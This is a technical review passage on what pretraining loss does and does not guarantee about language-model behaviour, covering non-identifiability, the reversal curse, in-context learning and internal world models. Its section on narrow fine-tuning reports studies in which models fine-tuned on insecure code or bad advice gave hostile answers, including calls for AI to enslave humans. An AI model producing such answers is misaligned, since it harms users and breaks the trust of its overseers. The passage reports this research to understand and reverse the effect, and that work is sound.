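A low loss on new text shows that a model predicts well, on average, one token at a time, but people use language models to write whole passages, often in reply to prompts that look nothing like the training text. Minimising the loss gives some guarantee about whole passages, but only when they continue ordinary text.

### What minimising the loss guarantees

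Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that a model trained only to predict the next token can also write realistic longer passages. They measure realism with a tester, a program that reads the beginning of a real document and then $k$ more tokens, which come either from the same document or from the model. The tester outputs 1 if it finds a fault and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's tokens than for the real ones, averaged over positions in real documents. A tester that flags 12% of the model's continuations and 2% of the real ones has an advantage of 0.1.

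If a model's loss is $x$ nats per token above the entropy of text, the KL divergence limits any tester's advantage on $k$ tokens to $\sqrt{kx/2}$, however much computation the tester uses. The corrected Chinchilla formula puts Chinchilla's loss 0.157 nats per token above the entropy, so the limit is 0.28 for one token and 0.89 for ten. From 13 tokens on, the limit exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage, so it no longer restricts the tester.

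The main theorem improves on this by requiring the tester, like the model, to be a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a fixed amount of memory forward. The proof uses a successful tester to build a better model. It divides the text into blocks of $k$ tokens, multiplies the model's probability for every block that the tester flags by $e^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the tester's advantage, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With a suitable starting point for the blocks, this lowers the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ nats per token. The improved model is also a recurrent network, somewhat larger than the original because it includes the tester.

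A developer can therefore train a model, train a slightly larger one and compare their losses. If some permitted tester had an advantage of $\varepsilon$ against the first model, the second model's loss would be at least $\varepsilon^2/4k$ lower, so a smaller drop rules out such a tester. For $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the threshold is 0.00025 nats. The loss can't keep falling by that much with every increase in size, so if the developer picks the starting size at random from a large enough range, the first comparison will show a smaller drop at least 90% of the time.

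The theorem requires the prefixes to come from the training distribution and the tester to stay within fixed limits on size and running time. Training must also find the lowest loss that a network of the given size can reach, which gradient descent does not guarantee. The proof does not cover transformers. The required model size grows only polynomially with $k$ and doesn't depend on the length of the document, but the bound on running time contains the factor $(k2^k)^{O(k/\varepsilon^2)}$. For $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, this is about $10^{4010}$ steps.

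Some text takes a lot of computation to predict. Suppose the training text contains large numbers followed by their prime factors. A tester can check the factors by multiplying them, but nobody knows a fast way to find them, so a model that predicts them correctly has to solve a much harder problem than the tester does.

### Two models with the same loss

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that many useful abilities of language models do not follow from a low test loss, because the loss leaves some behaviour unidentifiable. Behaviour is unidentifiable if even unlimited data from the distribution would not determine it uniquely.

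In their example, every training text is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb or aaabbb. Two rules describe these texts: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a follows a b. Suppose a text with $n$ a's has probability $2^{-n}$. Then the next token after any run of a's is equally likely to be a or b, and every token after the first b is certain. The following two models both reproduce these probabilities exactly.

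| Prefix | True next token | Counting model | Stopping model |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | a or b, ½ each | a or b, ½ each | a or b, ½ each |
| aab | b | b | b |
| aabb | end of text | end of text | end of text |
| abaa | undefined | b | end of text |

Once an a has followed a b, the counting model adds whichever letter has appeared less often until the counts are equal. It completes "abaa" as "abaabb". The stopping model ends the text immediately, which leaves three a's and one b. Both models have an expected loss of 1.39 nats per text, the entropy of the source. The prefix "abaa" never occurs in the source, so it contributes nothing to the expected loss, and more data from the same source would not change that.

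Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on texts of this kind with up to 256 letters, then tested the models on every eight-letter prompt that breaks the order rule or already has too many b's. The models completed 43.7% of these prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's, averaged over 20 random seeds. Other models received extra training on correct or incorrect completions of ungrammatical prompts.

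| Training | Loss on grammatical text | Ungrammatical prompts completed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With incorrect completions added | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With correct completions added | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are not exactly equal, but the gap between the first two rows is smaller than the variation between seeds. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias and compare it with a score of zero before training. A stricter baseline is a model that always stops immediately, which would score 27.5% because 69 of the 251 ungrammatical prompts already contain four a's and four b's. Ordinary training still beats this baseline, but by a smaller margin than over zero.

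*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with five architectures and six artificial languages. On the same language, the transformer kept the numbers of a's and b's equal for 66% of ungrammatical prompts, compared with 38% for the LSTM, an older recurrent design, and 30% for Mamba, a newer design without attention. These scores are higher than in the original experiment partly because they record the best accuracy each model reached. The transformer's loss was slightly higher, at 0.022 against 0.019 for the other two.

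The order reversed for texts made of b's followed by an even number of a's. The LSTM kept the number of a's even for every ungrammatical prompt, while the transformer did so for only 7%. The transformer also failed on most grammatical prompts, although its loss of 0.039 was close to the LSTM's 0.037. Models with similar losses can therefore differ greatly in how well they follow a rule, even on text from the training source.

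Mészáros and colleagues also adapted Solomonoff's ideal learner to this problem. On text from the training source, the predictions of Solomonoff's learner approach the true probabilities whatever positive starting weights it gives to programs. The adapted learner's answers to impossible prompts still depend on those weights, even after unlimited data. Mészáros and colleagues keep Solomonoff's preference for shorter programs, so the learner extends the simplest rules that fit.

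### Nearly equal losses and identical functions

Real text contains typing errors, unfinished sentences and random strings, so hardly any prompt has a probability of exactly zero. If every prompt has some positive probability, only one function reaches the minimum loss. But actual models do not reach that minimum, and many different functions have a loss only slightly above it.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, guessing uniformly gives a loss about 9.0 nats per token above the estimated entropy of text. A model could therefore match Chinchilla's predicted loss by giving perfect probabilities at 98.3% of positions and guessing uniformly at the other 1.7%. The average loss alone doesn't rule out such a model, though nobody expects training to produce one. Reizinger and colleagues call a property $\varepsilon$-non-identifiable if a model can lack it while staying within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$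 from a distribution that has it. They prove that in-context learning is $\varepsilon$-non-identifiable in an artificial setting.

Two models can also compute exactly the same function and still respond differently to further training. Consider a model with two inputs and the output

$$a_1w_1x_1 + a_2w_2x_2.$$

Model A starts with $a_1=1$ and $a_2=0.1$, and model B with $a_1=0.1$ and $a_2=1$. Both start with $w_1=w_2=0$, so they output zero for every input. A developer fine-tunes them on examples where both inputs are 1 and the right output is 1. The gradient for each $w$ is proportional to the matching $a$, so model A learns to use mainly the first input and model B the second. With small training steps, A ends up computing $0.99x_1+0.01x_2$ and B $0.01x_1+0.99x_2$. Both fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, but when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, A outputs 0.99 and B outputs 0.01.

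### Equal pretraining loss with different later results

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed similar effects in transformers that predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. They generated the training text from known random processes, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Some models kept improving at later tasks after their loss levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. A simple classifier also did worse when its input was the true probabilities than when it was a trained model's internal features, so those features contained something useful beyond accurate predictions.

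Two papers from 2026 extend this to larger models and real text. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, a standard training method, with their own method on the same data. Standard training averages the gradients from several batches of text, all computed at the same parameter values. Nexus updates a copy of the model after each batch and uses the copy's total change in parameters as the gradient. This favours parameters at which the gradients from different batches point in the same direction.

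In a simple case of their argument, each source of text has a loss of $\frac a2\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2+c$, where $\theta_k$ is the best setting for source $k$. If $\sigma^2$ measures the spread of these settings, the expected loss on a new source exceeds the training loss by $a\sigma^2/K$, where $K$ is the number of training sources. A model with a small spread and a large $c$ can have the same training loss as one with a large spread and a small $c$, but the model with the smaller spread will do better on new sources.

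| | 1B, AdamW | 1B, Nexus | 3B, AdamW | 3B, Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss (nats) | 1.826 | 1.826 | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| Average of eight tests | 21.9% | 23.6% | 37.1% | 40.3% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 18.0% | 20.0% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 25.0% | 30.4% | 32.8% | 29.6% |

The gain of 15 percentage points on GSM8K is large for a loss difference of 0.004 nats. GPQA scores rose for the smaller model but fell for the larger one, so changes of a few points on a single test may be noise. The training data are also private, so the result is hard for others to reproduce.

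In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters using different amounts of weight decay, the penalty that pulls parameters towards zero. They then fine-tuned the models on reasoning tasks. In four of five groups of models, the weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning was larger than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss, and in the fifth the two were the same. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning.

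*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) provides substantial counterevidence. It studied over 6,000 model snapshots and found that the training data largely determined how pretraining loss related to loss on test questions. Architecture had little effect, and model size and optimiser settings had almost none. The paper concludes that two models with the same data and similar training losses will have closely matched test performance.

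These findings conflict less than they seem to. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers without fine-tuning, while Han and colleagues measured performance after it. Chen and colleagues' method improved the average loss on test questions by only about 0.03 nats, which would be hard to see in a trend fitted to thousands of models. Pretraining loss may therefore predict broad trends well but be a poor way to choose between two similar models. Even the broad trends aren't always simple. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined earlier data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that test performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases.

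### The reversal curse

A model can learn a fact in one direction and fail to use it in the other. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. When they asked GPT-4 to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they named the parent and asked for the celebrity, it answered correctly 33% of the time. They also fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B", and the models did no better than chance at producing A from B.

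Next-token training can leave a model unable to reverse a fact it has learned. A text that reads "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains the model to predict her name from his, but not his from hers. If the training text contains the fact only in this order, a model that can reverse it and one that can't may have the same loss.

Swapping the two terms in a true statement does not always give another true statement. For example, "Every cat is an animal" does not imply that every animal is a cat. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a reversal failure only when the question uses the inverse relation, such as "child of" for "parent of".

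Later experiments point to word order as the main cause. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used artificial collections of facts to separate the order of the names from the meaning of the relation. Models could learn what an inverse relation means and still fail to reverse facts. When the training text included both orders, accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical. Diffusion language models, which don't have to predict tokens from left to right, are also less sensitive to order. The remedy for ordinary models is therefore more varied training data, which requires knowing which variation is missing.

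### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on tasks unlike the fine-tuning examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including calls for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

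In a control experiment, users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The answers contained the same kind of flawed code, but the broad change did not appear, so exposure to bad code can't explain the result alone. The fine-tuning examples fit both a model that writes bad code only when asked to program and a model that is harmful in general. As with the two-input model above, the starting parameters and the training method affect which of these develops.

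In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal feature associated with toxic characters that became more active after such fine-tuning. Strengthening or weakening this feature changed how often the model gave harmful answers. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

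### Whether enough data removes the problem

One objection is that modern training sets are so large that hardly anything lies outside them. They contain many languages, computer logs, arguments, fiction and mistakes of every kind. The artificial texts of a's and b's are a poor model of such data because they exclude most prompts.

The coverage of the training data does matter. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the architecture, and training on examples in both orders largely removed the reversal curse. But GPT-4, despite its enormous training set, could not reverse many facts about famous people. A kind of input can appear in the training data too rarely for the model to learn it well.

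Deployment also changes which inputs are common. When a program uses a language model to repair software, the model's prefix might contain a developer's instructions, a user's request, files written last week, error messages and thousands of tokens that the model itself produced earlier. Each part may resemble something in the pretraining text, but web pages written before such programs existed contain few examples of the whole combination. Any mistake the model makes at one step also becomes part of the prefix for the next. Cao and Vempala's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to prefixes taken from real documents.

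Developers deal with much of this by fine-tuning the model on collected conversations and records of software use, so that such inputs are no longer new to it. This works for the kinds of input they anticipate, but the model's behaviour then depends on a second training distribution and on how the fine-tuning generalises from it.

Users also choose their prompts, whereas the expected loss averages over prompts that nobody chose for their effect on the model. Like a rare skill, dangerous answers after one prefix in ten million barely affect a model's average loss, but someone who finds one of these prefixes can use it every time.

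## Learning from examples in the prompt

A user can also teach the model a task by putting examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give an example in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. After the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the language model GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability as the next word after "Marie Curie was". If the first two lines had given occupations, the last line would have called for an occupation too.

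The function that pretraining fits is therefore itself a learner, whose input can include a small training set. Generalisation happens at two levels. Parameters fitted to one collection of documents have to work on new documents, and within a single prompt the model has to generalise from a few examples to the next case. The bounds for language models described earlier compare the model's size with the number of training documents or tokens, so a user can't work out from them how many examples to put in a prompt.

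### Inferring which task applies

Xie and colleagues explain in-context learning as Bayesian inference. They suppose that each document has a hidden topic or task, which they call a concept. The concept affects every sentence, so a model that predicts documents well has to infer it from the text so far. The model can then infer the concept shared by a list of examples in the same way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the country lists in the training text pair each country with its capital, and the other 80% pair it with its largest city. Where the two cities differ, the writer puts the wrong one 10% of the time. A prompt gives three examples and ends with Turkey, whose capital is Ankara and whose largest city is Istanbul.

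| Latest example | Probability that the list gives capitals | Probability of "Ankara" for Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 26% |
| France: Paris | 20% | 26% |
| Canada: Ottawa | 69% | 65% |
| Australia: Canberra | 95% | 86% |

Paris is both the capital and the largest city, so the first example changes nothing. Ottawa is nine times as likely in a list of capitals, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 9:4, and Canberra multiplies them by nine again. The prediction averages over the possible tasks $\theta$:

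$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid \text{prompt}, \theta)\;p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Prompts differ from ordinary documents, however. A prompt may give Einstein's nationality and then Gandhi's, whereas a biography of Einstein would usually go on to his work. Xie and colleagues prove that inference can succeed despite these jumps between examples. In their setting, each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step, and the concept determines how likely each move is. Every example provides some evidence against a wrong concept, but the unnatural jump to the next example can cancel part of it. If the evidence exceeds this loss for every wrong concept, the prediction becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. For example, with 2 nats of evidence per example and 0.5 nats lost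 at each jump, ten examples reduce the odds of a wrong concept by a factor of $e^{15}$, or about 3 million. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence.

The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept appeared in training. Xie and colleagues tested the idea on small models trained on an artificial language with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) also assumes an optimal predictor, and proves that how fast the predictor settles on the right task depends on the pretraining distribution.

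### Gradient descent on the prompt's examples

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows that one simplified attention layer can perform the same calculation as one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

Take a linear model $Wx$ that starts at $W=0$, and $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$. One step of size $\eta$ on the mean squared error (with the usual factor of ½) changes the prediction for a new input $x$ from zero to

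$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

An attention layer can compute this sum. It compares the new input with each example's input, uses the result as a weight, and adds up the weighted answers. Suppose the examples are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2), the new input is 3 and $\eta$ is 0.5. The weights are 3, 6 and −3, so the weighted answers are 6, 24 and 6. Their sum, 36, multiplied by $0.5/3$ gives 6, which is correct because every answer is twice its input. One step is enough in this case, but more layers can carry out more steps.

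When von Oswald and colleagues trained one such layer on random regression problems with ten inputs, its predictions matched those of gradient descent almost perfectly. Its weights also matched the ones they had worked out by hand, apart from a rescaling that has no effect. Deeper networks learned to improve on plain gradient descent. But the layers left out softmax, the step that makes ordinary attention weights positive and add up to one, and the networks were trained only on regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

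Evidence from pretrained language models is much weaker. Dai and colleagues reported in 2023 that examples in the prompt changed a model's internal activity in much the same way as fine-tuning on them. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) re-examined this claim in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, using the same kind of 1.3-billion-parameter model. On five text-classification datasets, the similarity between the changes from prompting and from fine-tuning was 0.04 to 0.17 for the trained model, where 1 means the same direction. An untrained model, which can't learn in context, scored 0.04 to 0.18. On a second measure, based on attention weights, the trained model did better than the untrained one on three of the five datasets.

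Deutch and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning adjusts each layer using gradients that pass back through the later layers. When a model reads a prompt, a layer receives information only from earlier ones. A version of gradient descent with the same limit resembled in-context learning more closely, but the similarity scores were still low.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes the claim that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent, which the hand-built examples prove, from the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. The hand-built layer would need more than 99.99% of the entries in two of its matrices to be zero, whereas far fewer of the entries in the language model LLaMA-7B are close to zero.

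In-context learning depends on the order of the examples, which is further evidence against the second claim. In Xie and colleagues' artificial language, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Order would have no effect on gradient descent over a whole batch, which averages over the examples. This argument does not exclude gradient descent on one example at a time, but Shen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning LLaMA-7B and prompting it changed its output probabilities in different ways. They consider the equivalence an open hypothesis.

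The Bayesian and gradient descent accounts are compatible in principle, because the first concerns which predictions the model makes and the second how it computes them. For linear regression with normally distributed weights and noise, the Bayesian answer is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent with the right amount of weight decay converges to the same answer.

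### How many tasks pretraining needs

If a model only infers which familiar task applies, it should do badly on a new one. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a list of eight random weights $w$, and each sequence contained up to 16 examples, each pairing an input $x$ with the answer $w\cdot x$ plus noise. They varied $M$, the number of different tasks in pretraining, and compared the trained transformers with two ideal learners.

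One ideal learner knows the $M$ pretraining tasks and nothing else. It predicts with a weighted average of their weights, in which task $i$ counts in proportion to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big),$$

where the sum covers the examples in the prompt and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This learner has the lowest possible expected loss on the pretraining distribution. The other is ridge regression, which is best when a task can have any weights.

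With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like the first learner and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it began to do better than that learner on new ones. Training on more sequences per task moved the transformer away from ridge regression until the number of tasks reached a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above the threshold, more sequences moved it closer to ridge regression, even though ridge regression has a higher loss on the pretraining tasks, and the transformer could solve new tasks about as well as ridge regression.

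Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the pretraining tasks can't fully explain in-context learning. Above a threshold number of pretraining tasks, their transformer acted as if any task were possible, although its training data contained a fixed list. The predictor that minimises the pretraining loss would not do this, so the preference must come from the network or its training. The threshold was lower with stronger weight decay and in a smaller network. It roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, which is slow compared with the growth in the space of possible tasks.

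Later work found similar transitions elsewhere. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports them in several settings, including one where the model predicts the colours of balls drawn from urns. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measures diversity by something other than the number of tasks and finds a transition in both linear and nonlinear regression. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a simplified form of attention that had already been solved mathematically, and finds that the transition remains when the pretraining tasks have extra structure and does not depend on the test tasks.

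Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, find that the ability to handle new tasks can also disappear. Their documents come from $D$ topics, each with its own fixed probabilities for the $K$ tokens of the vocabulary. On a document with a new topic, the best prediction after $t$ tokens is

$$\frac{\text{number of times the token has appeared} + 1}{t + K}.$$

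If there are four possible tokens, a token that has appeared in five of the six positions so far gets a probability of 6/10. This rule works for any topic, and learning it takes about $K^2/2G$ training tokens, where $G$ is the average reduction in loss compared with guessing uniformly. Learning the $D$ training topics takes at least about $DK$ tokens, because each topic has roughly $K$ probabilities to estimate. With many topics, a model therefore learns the general rule first. Once it has enough data to learn the individual topics, it switches to recognising them, which lowers its loss on familiar topics and raises it on new ones.

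One-layer transformers switched at the predicted amount of data. For 512 topics and 32 tokens, $DK$ is 16,384 tokens, or 128 documents of the length used. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the switch is inevitable as the data grow, unless something such as regularisation prevents it. They object to calling the later stage memorisation because the model has learned the topics rather than the individual documents.

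This is hard to reconcile with the regression experiment, where more data above the threshold made the transformer better at new tasks. Lack of data is an unlikely explanation, because a model with 32,768 regression tasks had 262,144 regression weights to learn and the standard training run contained about 2 billion example answers. Raventós and colleagues suspect some implicit regularisation, but it is unknown whether much longer training would eventually make their models specialise. It is also unclear how either result applies to language, because there is no agreed way to divide a text collection into tasks and count them.

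### A risk bound for both levels

Kong and colleagues derive a bound that separates learning across documents from learning within one. In their text model, a universal linguistic function $g$ captures what is common to all documents, such as "nice" being a likelier continuation than "cat" after "the weather was". A context function $h$, which varies from document to document, makes "beer" more likely in a story set in a bar. The probability of the next token $v$ is proportional to

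$$\exp\big(g(\text{recent tokens})\cdot\phi_1(v) + h(\text{recent tokens})\cdot\phi_2(v)\big),$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are two embeddings of the vocabulary. Training can estimate $g$ from all the documents together. It can't provide $h$ for a new document, so the model has to estimate that function from the document's own text.

The proof shows that a transformer can do this with attention. It finds earlier passages in the document with similar tokens and averages the embeddings of the tokens that followed, giving closer matches more weight. Statisticians call this a Nadaraya–Watson estimator. The average is noisy if too few passages count as similar, and it includes irrelevant ones if too many do.

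For $n$ training documents, a prefix of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $W$ tokens, the expected excess loss on the next token is at most of the order

$$\frac Wn + n^{-a} + T^{-b} + W^{-c},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The exponents are $a = 2\beta_1/(m_1r_1 + 2\beta_1)$, $b = 2\beta_2/(r_2(m_2-1) + 2\beta_2)$ and $c = 2\beta_2/(m_2-1)$. Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ measure the smoothness of $g$ and $h$, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the lengths of the embeddings, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers of recent tokens that each function uses. The first term is the cost of learning the embeddings, and the second is the cost of learning $g$. Both shrink with more training documents. The third is the cost of learning $h$, and only a longer prefix reduces it. The last term arises because a finite vocabulary leaves gaps between embeddings.

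If $\beta_2=1$, $m_2=3$ and $r_2=2$, the third term is $T^{-1/3}$, so making the prefix eight times as long halves it. With embeddings of 100 numbers and ten recent tokens, the term is about $T^{-0.002}$, and making the prefix 1,000 times as long reduces it by 1.4%. Kong and colleagues conjecture that transformers avoid this curse of dimensionality when the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. Their theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible training loss and that new documents come from the same source as the training documents.

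### Nearly the same distribution without in-context learning

A small excess loss on such documents doesn't guarantee in-context learning. Reizinger and colleagues prove this with two distributions. The first, $p$, is of the kind that Xie and colleagues studied, and it gives the right answer once a prompt contains enough examples. The second, $q$, agrees with $p$ almost everywhere, but after prompts with exactly $n$ examples it swaps the probabilities of the two most likely answers, so its top answer is wrong.

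Suppose the two most likely answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 under $p$. Swapping them adds a KL divergence of $0.6\ln 2 - 0.3\ln 2 = 0.21$ nats, but only after such a prompt. If one text in a billion has this form, the divergence between $p$ and $q$ is about $2\times10^{-10}$ nats. Prompts with more examples are even rarer, so for large enough $n$ the divergence falls below any chosen limit. This is a case of the non-identifiability described earlier, with prompts that are possible but extremely rare.

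The proof uses a different $q$ for each number of examples, so it does not produce a single model that fails on prompts of every length. It also gives no reason to think that training would find any of these distributions. But Xie and colleagues found a milder case among models they trained. In the artificial language with 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 and answered 81% of prompts correctly. An LSTM had a slightly higher loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly.

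## Internal models of the world

Text often depends on things it does not state, such as the task behind a prompt or the positions of the pieces in a chess game. A world model is an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever the text describes, which a language model uses to make predictions. Researchers disagree about how complete this representation has to be. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) accepts any learned representation that captures some aspect of an environment and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. By that standard, a model that has learned half of a city's streets has a world model. Other researchers test whether the model's whole street map is consistent.

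### What the best predictor has to keep

Consider a process with two hidden states, A and B. At each step, an observer sees only a symbol, "a" or "b", and the process then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or switches to the other. The symbol matches the state with probability 0.8, so state A usually shows "a" and state B usually shows "b".

Before the first symbol appears, both states are equally likely. If the first symbol is a, Bayes' rule raises the probability of state A to 0.8. The process may then switch states, so the probability of state A at the next step is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. The probability that the next symbol is also a is $0.74 \times 0.8 + 0.26 \times 0.2 = 0.644$.

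| Symbols so far | Probability of A at the latest step | Probability of A at the next step | Probability that the next symbol is a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.644 |
| a, a | 0.919 | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| a, b | 0.416 | 0.433 | 0.460 |
| b, a | 0.584 | 0.567 | 0.540 |

A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states. The last two rows contain the same symbols in a different order but have different belief states, so symbol counts alone don't determine the belief state. Once the observer has the belief state, the earlier symbols add nothing to any prediction, however far ahead.

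The same calculation works for any number of hidden states. Let the row vector $\eta$ hold the current probabilities, and let entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ be the probability that the process, when in state $i$, shows $x$ and moves to state $j$. After symbol $x$, the belief state for the next step is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}.$$

The denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, so the new probabilities sum to one. In the example, $T^{(a)}$ has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the numerator is (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by its sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26).

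In this process, the next-token probabilities reveal the belief state, but in others they don't. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins partway through and reads 0, 1 knows that the random bit comes next, followed by a 0. One who reads 1, 0 can't tell which of the two was the random bit. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities couldn't distinguish the two cases, so it would do worse one step later.

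A recurrent network would have to keep this difference in its memory. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the argument applies less directly to a transformer, which can look back at the whole prefix at every step. They also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts one of their processes perfectly without a linear representation of the belief states. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether training produces such representations.

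### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states. A belief state is a probability distribution over these three states, and can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The belief states of this process form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers used linear regression to map the network's 64 last-layer activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, to belief states. The resulting points closely reproduced the fractal.

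A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. This suggests that the original shape was not just a result of the regression having 64 input variables and so being flexible enough to fit many shapes.

In a second process, many of the 36 belief states have the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, compared with 31% for distances between next-token probabilities. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. They did not test whether the networks used these representations, and their processes had at most five hidden states.

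Text depends on many hidden factors at once, and a belief state that covers every combination quickly becomes too large. In one experiment in *Transformers learn factored representations*, by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), the data came from five independent components. A joint belief state would take 242 numbers, but separate belief states need only two numbers per component, or ten in all. The trained networks used about ten dimensions, even when they had room for the joint version. When the components were not fully separable, the networks still learned separate representations first, losing some accuracy, and added dimensions later.

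Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended this to two components that respond to each other's output. They replaced the part of the activations that represented one component's belief state and left the other part unchanged. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the one implied by the new belief state. The intervention worked less well for some other processes. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports similar geometry for processes that the mathematics of quantum theory describes more compactly than ordinary hidden states do.

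All these networks were trained from the start on artificial processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues instead gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models. Linear regression on the activations explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the belief states. For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the hidden state than the next-token probabilities did. Editing the activations moved the output towards the predictions for a different belief state.

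The models' predictions were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B's were typically about as accurate as predictions from a table based on the last three to five letters, although its activations contained enough information to do better. Balcells and colleagues also selected processes that the models could predict well, so the results may not carry over to other processes.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. While a language model wrote the text, he pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and he switched to a neighbouring one about every 20 tokens. A linear readout of a small transformer trained on this text identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. The readout also explained 49% of the variation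 in the ideal observer's belief state. It explained 41% for a network trained on text with the same directions but no ring order, so recognising the directions accounted for most of the result.

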